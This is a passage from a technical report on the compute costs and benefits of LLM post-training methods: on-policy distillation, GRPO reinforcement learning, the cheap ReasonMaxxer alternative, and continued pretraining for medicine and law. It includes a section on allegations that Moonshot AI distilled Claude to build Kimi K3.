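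The "growing start" version begins with a single token and adds 256 at each step, so it covers about 15,000 tokens by the sixtieth and last step. It matches full on-policy distillation with about a third of the compute. The abstract overstates the savings when it claims matching performance with up to 47 times less compute. The runs that save that much use only the first 256 tokens, and they reached 30.8% on AIME 2024 rather than 44.2%. Training on such short starts also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's GPQA score from 11.2% to 1.0%.

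Surprisingly, much of the benefit comes from the start of a solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the student and teacher models differ most in the early tokens, which set the plan for the solution. Training on 1,024 tokens from the beginning gave 34.8% on AIME 2024 after 30 steps, while equally long stretches from later on gave between 15.8% and 23.8%.

For mathematics alone, on-policy distillation hardly beats ordinary distillation. The team used AIME 2024 to pick the best version of each model, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test, and the ordinary method scored slightly higher on it. The ordinary method also used a different teacher, QwQ-32B, whose solutions already existed, so the 56.7 hours don't include the time to generate them. The on-policy student was better outside mathematics, by about 7 points on GPQA and 11 on a broad test of knowledge.

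Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found two further limits of on-policy distillation. The student improves quickly but then stalls or even gets worse, and the method works poorly when teacher and student come from different model families. Their alternative is ordinary reinforcement learning that uses the teacher's scores only to weight the tokens in successful attempts. It beat on-policy distillation by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average across three students.

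### The dispute over distilling closed models

Someone who wants to copy a closed model but can't see its token probabilities has to collect its written answers. Collecting them on a large scale has become a diplomatic issue.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports Anthropic's figures of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges, including over 3.4 million by Moonshot. If each of Moonshot's exchanges had yielded one usable example, it would have had nearly three times as many as OpenThoughts used. That would be plenty to change a model, but the number of exchanges doesn't show what Moonshot did with them.

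Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful at the time. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. He called distillation legitimate when it is used to make smaller models.

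He did not provide the underlying evidence, and outsiders' findings are suggestive at best. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, measured how often K3 introduces itself as Claude and found that it did so in a substantial share of answers. This makes it likely that the training data included Claude's text, but that text could have come from public web pages or datasets, and not necessarily from Fable 5. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 is much weaker in cybersecurity and mathematics than its headline scores would suggest. That would fit distillation, but it would also fit a company that had focused on other areas.

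The defence is no better documented than the accusation. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that K3 was in internal testing by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil. Moonshot had not replied when NDTV published its report. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation outright and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

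Even if the allegation is true, the results above are weak evidence of how much Claude contributed to K3, because they come from student models of up to 32 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion and needed an enormous pretraining run of its own. A few million of Claude's answers could have saved Moonshot a good deal of post-training, but they couldn't have replaced that run.

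## What does reinforcement learning cost, and what does it add?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without a stronger teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. Recent runs on models with up to 9 billion parameters cost roughly $40 to $500 each, and one estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model is $103,000. Generating the attempts often takes longer than learning from them. The trained model usually gets more answers right on the first try, but researchers disagree about whether it can solve problems that it couldn't solve before training.

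### One training step

The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One step works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem.
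4. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of better attempts more probable and those of worse attempts less probable.

The formula for the advantage is

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose three of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success has more influence.

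Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too, and only a large number of attempts evens this out. To stop a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much, the program maximises the average over all tokens of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps r within set limits. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, used limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a correct attempt has become 28% more probable, the step stops pushing it up.

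When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 7.7% of the time, so it takes 13 groups on average to get one the model can learn from. At one success in 10,000 attempts, it takes about 1,250 groups. The method depends heavily on what the starting model can already do.

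### Why generation takes so long

Supervised fine-tuning can reuse the same examples throughout, but in reinforcement learning the model changes with every step and has to generate new attempts each time. According to *SortedRL* (2026), the main limit on generation speed is how fast the chip can fetch the weights and a cache of intermediate results from memory.

A few very long attempts make the problem worse. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B finished half of its attempts within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds, so the hardware spent nearly a minute on the last 1%. *APRIL* (2025) describes the same pattern on a maths dataset, where more than half of the attempts ended within a few thousand tokens while others ran close to the limit of 32,768.

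Raising the length limit can therefore make training much slower. In *TAILROLL* (2026), doubling the limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens lengthened a training step for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 minutes to 52. Generation took 62% of the longer step. Handling the longest attempts more efficiently brought the step down to 41 minutes.

Generation's share of the time varies a lot between projects. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements of 70%, 85% and over 90%, but its own measurements are 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long reasoning. In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, and generation took 125 seconds per step, about 40% of the total.

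Reinforcement learning can take much longer than the compute rule predicts. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the same problems. At the training speed assumed for supervised fine-tuning, the estimated FLOPs would take 2.6 hours for Qwen and 3.1 for Olmo on a single chip. The actual runs took 5.5 and 14.1 hours. Olmo wrote much longer answers to coding problems, which took up nearly half of its time.

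Several estimates above assume that generation runs at a tenth of training speed. In the same experiments, when the two models only generated answers to MATH-500 problems, Olmo reached about 12% of the training speed and Qwen about 46%. An H100 would do somewhat worse than the H200 used in these runs, because its memory is slower. A tenth is a reasonable guess for Olmo but probably several times too low for Qwen.

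### What measured runs cost

This table gives GPU-hours for GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues, who used H200s, and by Zhong and colleagues, who used H800s. The costs assume $6.88 an hour for the H200, as quoted earlier, and $2.74 an hour for the H800, which is the October 2026 price of an H100. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Model | Task | GPU-hours | Approximate cost | Score before | Score after |
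|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Code, maths and science | 5.5 | $38 | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Code, maths and science | 14.1 | $97 | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Online shopping | 31 | $85 | 1.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Science experiments | 40 | $110 | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Science experiments | 89 | $245 | 1.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Household tasks | 120 | $330 | 34.1% | 82.1% |
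| Qwen3.5-9B | Household tasks | 177 | $490 | 34.6% | 62.7% |

The first two rows combine three runs, each with its own LoRA adapter and 400 to 500 training problems. Training Olmo cost two and a half times as much as training Qwen and gained about a sixth as many points. Olmo's training took longest on coding problems, but its score on them didn't improve.

The agents worked in text simulations of a web shop, a science lab and a house. Some of their very large gains probably came from learning which commands the simulation accepts and when to stop, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model knows nothing about shopping. The 4-billion-parameter model ended well ahead of the larger one on household tasks, which shows how unpredictable a single run can be.

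These costs cover only the final run. Zhong and colleagues also tested ten newer methods that add guidance to GRPO during training. Only two beat GRPO's average score, and both took nearly a fifth longer. Nine of the 132 runs finished at least 20 points below their earlier peak, so an operator needs to save intermediate versions and may have to repeat runs. The whole comparison used 12,124 GPU-hours, worth about $33,000, while the average GRPO run cost about $190.

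### How little the training changes

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* examines four pairs of models, each a base model and a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The base model answered the MATH-500 problems, and Akgül and colleagues checked which token the trained model would have preferred at each step.

The trained models preferred a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions. Nearly always, their choice was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and on average it was about the second. The exceptions made up at most 0.12% of all positions. The disagreements were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, which the researchers measured by entropy:

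H = −Σ p × log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If one token is certain, H is 0, and if two are equally likely, it is 0.69. Entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher at the positions where the models disagreed than elsewhere.

The researchers then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, while random replacements didn't help. Both models always wrote their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement had to reproduce the trained model's text and therefore its accuracy. The researchers nevertheless treat these results as proof that the few changed tokens cause the whole improvement.

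A second, more informative test used the trained model's choices only where the base model's entropy was above a fixed threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model for one pair, came close for another and recovered much of the gain for the other two. So a base model's uncertainty is a good indication of where reinforcement learning will change it.

The base model may still have been unlikely to find these solutions itself. In a 500-token answer, 1% to 4% is between 5 and 20 tokens, and each can send the solution in a different direction. Suppose a solution needs ten tokens that the base model ranks second, with a probability of 20% each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Small changes at these tokens can together turn a solution the model would almost never write into its usual answer.

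### A substitute for a few dollars

Akgül and colleagues used these findings to design a much cheaper method, which they call ReasonMaxxer:

1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 maths problems.
2. The researchers keep 50 problems that it solved in some attempts but not in others, which gives 1,000 solutions.
3. They mark the tokens where the model's entropy was high, usually a few percent of the total.
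4. They train a LoRA adapter to make the marked tokens from correct solutions more probable and those from wrong solutions less probable, weighted by the same advantage as in GRPO. A penalty keeps the model's predictions at all other positions close to the original.

This method amounts to a single round of reinforcement learning, although it is called "RL-free". It rewards the model for correct attempts and penalises it for wrong ones. The model writes all its solutions before training starts, which removes most of the compute needed for generation. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on only the correct solutions raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while using both correct and wrong ones raised it to 50.2%.

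The table shows average scores on six maths tests, with the best-scoring publicly available RL-trained version of each model for comparison:

| Starting model | Before | ReasonMaxxer | Best version trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.2% ($4) | 28.7% ($200, estimate) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 47.2% ($5) | 48.5% ($6,300, estimate) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 44.0% ($25) | 43.6% ($103,000, estimate) |
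| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 8.9% ($8) | 5.5% ($600, estimate) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9% | 40.1% ($4) | 35.6% ($2,268, estimate) |

The two largest estimates are for the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which published no training times. Akgül and colleagues inferred the hours from its training scripts and another project's speeds, then took the midpoint of a plausible range. The $103,000 estimate corresponds to about 41,000 H100-hours, which is believable because a 32-billion-parameter run in *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) used 128 GPUs for 11 days, or 33,800 GPU-hours, and completed only 385 steps.

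SimpleRL-Zoo is a safer comparison because the project did report its hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. That run cost about $600 and averaged 41.0%, a lower score than the $5 method's. The saving is about 120-fold, compared with over 1,200-fold against Open-Reasoner-Zero.

The test scores are more doubtful than the costs. After training that cost an estimated $103,000, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 43.6%, nearly five points below the 7-billion-parameter model from the same project. The distilled DeepSeek model's 43.6% on MATH-500 is far below the score DeepSeek published for it. One version of that model fell from 9.2% to 7.5% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning.

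A limit on answer length could explain much of this, because an answer cut off before it finishes counts as wrong. Akgül and colleagues cut training texts at 8,192 tokens but don't state a limit for the tests. They also asked the distilled model for "a concise solution", which puts a model trained to reason at length at a disadvantage. ReasonMaxxer may therefore have taught some models to finish within the limit, as well as to reason better.

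The tests also cover only mathematics, and the method is limited to problems that the starting model sometimes solves. Full reinforcement learning keeps making new attempts, so the model can also learn from problems it begins to solve during training.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Much of this debate is about pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves pass@1 but that the base model does better when k is large (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025). Akgül and colleagues cite this paper in support of their view.

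Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If, after training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 60% but its pass@64 falls to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who will sample only one answer per problem, though it can solve fewer of the problems.

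The experiments by Chen and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average accuracy per attempt by 3.7 points and its pass@4 by only 2.1. For Olmo, however, accuracy rose by 0.6 points and pass@4 by 1.3. The Olmo gains are small enough to be noise, and four attempts are too few to show whether a starting model would overtake its trained version if given more.

Chen and colleagues also gave each method 24 attempts per problem and counted how many problems it solved at least once. Qwen3-8B solved 77.4% without any training and 77.8% when GRPO updated it during the test, but GRPO took nearly seven times as many GPU-hours. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't find new solutions, because the learning rate was a tenth of that in the main experiment and GRPO updated the model at most 47 times per test.

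Independent attempts also repeat many mistakes. On MATH-500, 47% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. When the researchers showed the model its previous attempt and the checker's feedback, it solved 80.8% of problems within 24 attempts, with its weights unchanged. Training it to give such improved answers without the feedback took 3.7 GPU-hours and produced an average test score of 64.7%, compared with 5.5 GPU-hours and 63.1% for GRPO.

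High scores at large k can also exaggerate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A correct final number in one of hundreds of attempts doesn't prove that the model found a valid solution.

Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and reported that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found genuine gains in controlled experiments, but only on problems at the edge of a model's competence, which are difficult but not out of reach. Akgül and colleagues count this as support for their position, but it also fits the opposing one, because a model that masters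 these problems can then start learning from harder ones.

### The starting model matters most

If training mainly makes a model use what it already knows, very little data might be enough. Yiping Wang and colleagues got large improvements by training on a single problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). This saves the work of collecting problems, but not much GPU time, since the model still has to attempt that problem many times.

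*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning considerably raised the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math models even when rewards were given at random or for wrong answers. Llama and Olmo models gained little or nothing from the same training. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from habits that the Qwen models already had. Researchers who test a training method only on Qwen models and mathematics could therefore credit it with gains that almost any training would have produced.

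The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 questions after reading only the first part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised, only correct rewards helped. This weakens many results on both sides of the debate, including ReasonMaxxer's, because most come from Qwen models and MATH-500.

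Further training can add little when the starting model is weak, as with Mistral-7B. SimpleRL-Zoo's reinforcement learning barely changed the model's average score, which went from 5.6% to 5.5%, and ReasonMaxxer added only 3.3 points. Part of the problem may be how the model formats its answers, since before this training it scored 7.0% on GSM8K's school maths but 19.9% on the much harder MATH-500.

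In Zhong and colleagues' runs on the science simulation, the 2-billion-parameter model reached a score of 0.83 within the first 10 steps and stayed there until step 100, while the 9-billion-parameter model reached 59. The researchers suggest that the smaller model rarely found anything better for training to reinforce. Two methods that gave it extra guidance during training raised its score to nearly 14. An operator whose model never succeeds can therefore start by distilling some worked solutions from a stronger teacher, then use reinforcement learning once the model gets some answers right.

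## What does it cost to specialise a model in a professional field?

A hospital can train an open-weight model to label radiology reports for about $6 in computing and teacher-model outputs, though the radiologists who check the labels cost far more. Training a model more broadly in medicine or law takes billions of tokens of text from the field. The GPU time cost about $700 in a recent project with a 7-billion-parameter model, and would have cost about $40,000 for an older one of the same size. Broad training is also less reliable, and many medical models answer medical questions no better than the general models they started from.

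A narrow task, such as deciding whether a contract contains a non-compete clause, has one kind of input and a short list of possible outputs. The starting model's earlier training has usually covered the vocabulary, so the model only has to be trained to make one decision. A broadly competent model has to handle questions that nobody listed in advance, so its training has to cover much more of the field.

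### A narrow task: labelling brain bleeds

Radiologists describe scans in free text, which makes it hard for a hospital to find every patient with a fresh brain bleed, for example. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to read head-scan reports and mark which of four kinds of bleeding each mentions: acute, subacute, chronic, or new bleeding on top of old. GPT-4o labelled 2,000 real reports, and the researchers trained LoRA adapters on 200 to 2,000 of them.

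They scored each label with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A model that finds every case but is wrong in a fifth of its positive labels scores 0.89. The table averages F1 over the four labels for 100 test reports, with 2,000 training reports in each of the last four rows:

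| Model | Average F1 | Reports with all four labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B before this training | 0.667 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 86% |
| Real reports, model writes its labels | 0.845 | 85% |
| Real reports, added classification layer | 0.792 | 75% |
| Invented reports, model writes its labels | 0.645 | 58% |
| Invented reports, added classification layer | 0.635 | 54% |

GPT-4o wrote the invented reports, using three real ones as a guide each time. They cost $33 to produce, compared with $5 for labelling real ones, and training on them did not improve the model. Even a small number of real reports helped. Based on the researchers' fitted line, F1 rises by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in reports, so 200 reports and 11 minutes of training would give an F1 of about 0.75.

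The best model took 1 hour 39 minutes to train on a single L40S, a cheaper chip than the H100. Mansuri and colleagues put the cost at $1.17, based on 71 cents an hour for electricity and the card's purchase price spread over three years. Renting a card may cost more. All 20 training runs in the study took 95 GPU-hours and cost $67 at the same rate. Labelling a report costs 0.016 cents on the hospital's own card and 0.24 cents with GPT-4o, so the savings cover the $6 for one run and its training labels after about 2,700 reports. Once the model is trained, the reports never have to leave the hospital.

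These figures exclude the cost of the radiologists' time. Three radiologists read each of the 100 test reports, and a trainee and a senior colleague read each of another 100, for a total of 500 readings. At two minutes per reading and the $60 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, the readings would cost about $1,000, or fifteen times the computing cost of the whole study.

The improvement in F1 is less certain than it looks, because about three-quarters of it comes from the subacute label, which applied to only five test reports. The rise from 66% to 85% in fully correct reports is firmer evidence, but all the reports came from one hospital. The model also learned the weaknesses of its teacher, GPT-4o, and both scored under 0.5 on chronic bleeding. Still, the result is consistent with the Supreme Court example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to classify opinions from R1's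 answers for 2,000 of them.

### What continued pretraining does that SFT does not

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict only the answers, which are about 42 tokens long in the radiology task. One pass through 2,000 reports therefore trains it on about 84,000 answer tokens. That is plenty for learning four yes-or-no decisions, but it covers very little of medicine.

Continued pretraining trains the model on every token of a textbook or court judgment, so the model can also pick up terminology, common patterns of argument and facts that nobody has turned into a question. This method needs far more text because most of the text is irrelevant to any given question.

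The best-known projects of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 500 billion tokens of code, and that the resulting Code Llama matched the general Llama 2 70B on coding tests. SaulLM-7B, a legal model, started from Mistral 7B and used 30 billion tokens. Llemma, for mathematics, and Meditron, for medicine, were made the same way. The table adds two newer projects, which the next parts describe. The GPU-hours in the last row are measured, and the others are estimates from the compute rule.

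| Model | Field | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Code | 500 billion | 14,600 | $40,000 | Matched Llama 2 70B on coding tests |
| SaulLM-7B | Law | 30 billion | 880 | $2,400 | Beat Mistral 7B on legal tests |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 2025 | Brazilian law | 12.6 billion | 740 | $2,000 | Beat the same model trained on general text |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2026 | German medicine | 9.5 billion | 251 | $690 | Nearly level with the general 14B model in judged answers |

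Code Llama's extra training took a fortieth of the compute used to pretrain Llama 2 70B, so specialising a small model to match a large one in this field took relatively little compute. But more text and larger models didn't always help. The later SaulLM models, with 54 and 141 billion parameters, were trained on 540 billion legal tokens, and the larger model did worse on some tasks.

### Sounding like a doctor comes first

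In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 7.3 million German web documents about medicine. They saved 18 versions of each model along the way. To keep the models able to converse, they merged each version with the original assistant by taking a kind of weighted average of their weights, in proportions that vary by layer. Merging takes almost no compute and avoids repeating the post-training.

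They tested each version in two ways. Multiple-choice medical questions measured knowledge. For open questions, GPT-5-mini compared the new model's answer with the original's and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a curve that rises and levels off to each set of scores and read off how many tokens it took to get 90% of the total gain:

- The judge's preferences got there after 1.7 billion tokens (median across the models), which is about $120 of GPU time for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.
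- Multiple-choice accuracy got there after 3.5 billion tokens, or about $250.

Separate ratings of the open answers suggest why. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factuality rose until the end of training. The mix of words in the answers, which is measured without a judge, also settled early, after 1.9 billion tokens. A hospital that stopped training when the answers sounded right could therefore get a model that writes like a German doctor but has learned less medicine than it could have from the training text.

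The evidence for this difference in timing is tentative. Only six models had curves clear enough to compare. Knowledge came later in five of them, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Also, no doctor checked the answers.

Some models did not improve. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did slightly worse in the judge's preferences than before training. On HealthBench, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals. The older Qwen2.5 models generally gained more in the judge's preferences than the Qwen3 models, perhaps because the newer models had less left to learn from this text.

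Where training worked, it could partly make up for a model's smaller size. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's preference score against the general Qwen2.5 14B from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the two are equal. The 3-billion-parameter model still lost clearly to the general 7-billion-parameter model, with a score of 0.16.

### Do larger models benefit more?

Doll and colleagues found that larger models gain less per FLOP. Training the smallest Qwen2.5 model cost about $80 and raised the judge's preference for it by about 13 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 20 points for $690.

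Doll and colleagues also cite an apparently opposite result from Malaquias Junior and colleagues, that specialising saves more compute as models get larger. But Doll and colleagues compared small models with large ones, while Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared specialised text with general text for models of the same size. A large model can gain a lot from specialised text and still need more compute per point than a small one.

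Malaquias Junior and colleagues started with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages and selected 8.4 billion tokens of legal text from them. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters either once on the whole collection or seven times on the legal part, so both used the same compute. They tested the models on 478 questions from Brazil's bar exam and scored each question by perplexity, which here is 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. A model that gives that letter a 50% probability scores 2, and one that guesses evenly among four options scores 4.

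The legal models beat the general ones at every size. For each to reach its best score, the general model needed 1.6 times as many tokens as the legal one at 1.5 billion parameters, and 4.3 times as many at 14 billion. At the H100 price used above, the 14-billion-parameter models would cost about $8,700 for the general version and $2,000 for the legal one. The researchers had expected the gap to shrink as models grew, because a large model has more room to learn the law along with everything else.

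The legal models reached better scores with less training, but it is less certain that this reduction in training grows with model size. The 14-billion-parameter model peaked after one and a half passes through the legal text, and the smallest peaked after four. Large models memorise repeated text sooner, so the early peak may partly reflect harm from further repetition. The trend also comes from only one field and four model sizes. For medicine and accounting, the web pages contained so little relevant text that the researchers had to accept much weaker matches, although specialising still helped.

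### Medical models that didn't beat their bases

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) compared seven public medical language models with the general models they came from. Each prompt included three example questions with answers. The medical models did significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest showed no significant difference.

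The three examples in the prompt make the comparison fairer, because a base model often answers in the wrong form and loses points on a question it could have answered. A medical model that was also trained on exam questions would look more knowledgeable on such a test simply because it answers with a letter. A follow-up, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), also tested ten medical models on working out what abbreviations mean in clinical notes. By one measure, two of the ten beat their base models without examples in the prompt, and none did with three.

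These models are old, but the result is a warning about newer ones too. Their makers mostly used public biomedical articles in English, which were probably already in general models' training data. Doll and colleagues trained on German medical text and Malaquias Junior and colleagues on Portuguese legal text, both of which are scarcer in pretraining data. This difference would explain much of the disagreement, but it also means that part of what those models learned may have been the language rather than the profession. Malaquias Junior and colleagues partly ruled this out by showing that models trained on general Portuguese text did better than the specialised ones on Portuguese exams in other subjects.

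### Choosing the mixture

Developers usually mix some general text into continued pretraining so that the model keeps its other abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, worked out a formula for how much to use:

L = E + A/N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ.

L is the model's loss on text from the field. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the compute rule, and r is the share of those tokens that come from the field. The other letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. The second term shrinks as the model grows, the third as it trains on more tokens, and the last as the field's share rises. The factor r^η makes extra tokens more useful when more of them come from the field. A second version of the formula predicts the loss on general text, with its own constants and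 with r as the share of general text.

Suppose a developer wants to specialise a 1.8-billion-parameter model in chemistry by training it on 10 billion tokens. The model's loss on general text is 2.860 before training, and the developer will accept a rise of 3%, to 2.946. The formulas predict that a mixture of 92.4% chemistry and 7.6% general text will give the lowest chemistry loss within this limit. When Que and colleagues trained the model on that mixture, its general loss was 2.9445, compared with a prediction of 2.9458.

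General text can even help with the field itself when specialised text is scarce. For 5 billion tokens of music data, the formula gives a mixture of 73.2% music, or 1.8 billion added general tokens. This mixture had the lowest loss of the ten tested, 0.731, compared with 0.740 at 80% music. But the loss at 71% was 0.739, and such a large change over two percentage points suggests noise, so the evidence only supports a rough figure of around three-quarters music.

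Fitting the formula takes 27 training runs per field, on models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, so it is only worth doing before a much larger run. Que and colleagues also have a version for new fields that needs only a short trial run, using about 1% of the usual compute. The formula predicts loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better exam answers. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) offers another formula for choosing the mixture, and likewise finds that the best mixture depends on how many tokens the model will train on.

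### Putting the field into pretraining

Some researchers call it a fallacy that fine-tuning a finished model is the cheapest way to specialise it. It looks cheapest because someone else has paid for the pretraining. In experiments published in March 2026, the researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, either of general web text alone or of web text mixed with up to 5% from one field. They then fine-tuned all the models on that field until their loss on unseen text from it stopped falling. The fields were chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in text notation, with 300 million tokens each.

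Mixing 1% to 5% specialised text into the pretraining data gave better specialised models in all three fields, lowering the final loss by 0.8% in chemistry, 1.5% in proofs and 2.0% in music. A model pretrained only on general text needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to close these small gaps. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test.

The likely reason is memorisation. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on the field's text and starts to memorise the documents after about five passes. When the same text makes up 5% of the pretraining data, the model goes through it 33 times, but the general text around it slows memorisation. Mixing general text into fine-tuning didn't make up the difference.

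On proofs, the specialised 1-billion-parameter model even beat a 3-billion-parameter model that met the proofs only in fine-tuning. The smaller model costs more to train but less to use, so it pays off after enough use:

break-even tokens = extra training cost / saving per generated token.

By the compute rule, pretraining the small model takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, and fine-tuning the large one takes almost nothing by comparison. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so the small model saves 4 × 10^9 FLOPs per token. It would have to generate 300 billion tokens to save as much compute as its pretraining used. The researchers estimate about 1 trillion. At 1,000 tokens per request, that is 300 million to a billion requests, which a large online service may reach but a hospital almost certainly won't.

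The calculation also leaves out an outsider's main advantage, which is being able to download a heavily pretrained model for free. Both models in the comparison had 200 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas Olmo 3, which is free to download, had up to 5.9 trillion. An outsider who pretrained a small model to include the field's data early would give up nearly all of that pretraining. The argument therefore applies mainly to developers and very large users. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) address the same group in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, which gives a formula for how long to pretrain one shared model before copying it and training each copy on a different field. For K fields, the total is D + K × D′ tokens, with D for the shared stage and D′ for each copy. Someone who downloads a model gets the shared stage for free and can choose only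 how long to train each copy.

Outsiders can still use part of the finding by picking a base model whose developer included their field in pretraining, if the developer has published the data. With Olmo 3, they can also start from a checkpoint saved before pretraining ended. In the music experiments, a collection of only 30 million tokens worked better when it made up 1% of the last 20 billion pretraining tokens than when it was present from the start. Doing the same with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 580 H100-hours and cost $1,600, not counting the post-training that a base model still needs. Nobody in these experiments tried it on a model of that size, and it failed even on the small model when the collection had 3 million tokens.

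### Prompting, SFT or continued pretraining?

The first thing to try is a prompt with a few worked examples, on the strongest model that the organisation's privacy rules allow. Mansuri and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which general-purpose frontier models beat specialised clinical tools on medical tests. The organisation also loses little if it abandons the prompt. Prompting does require a set of at least a hundred test cases that an expert has checked, and any later training needs the same set.

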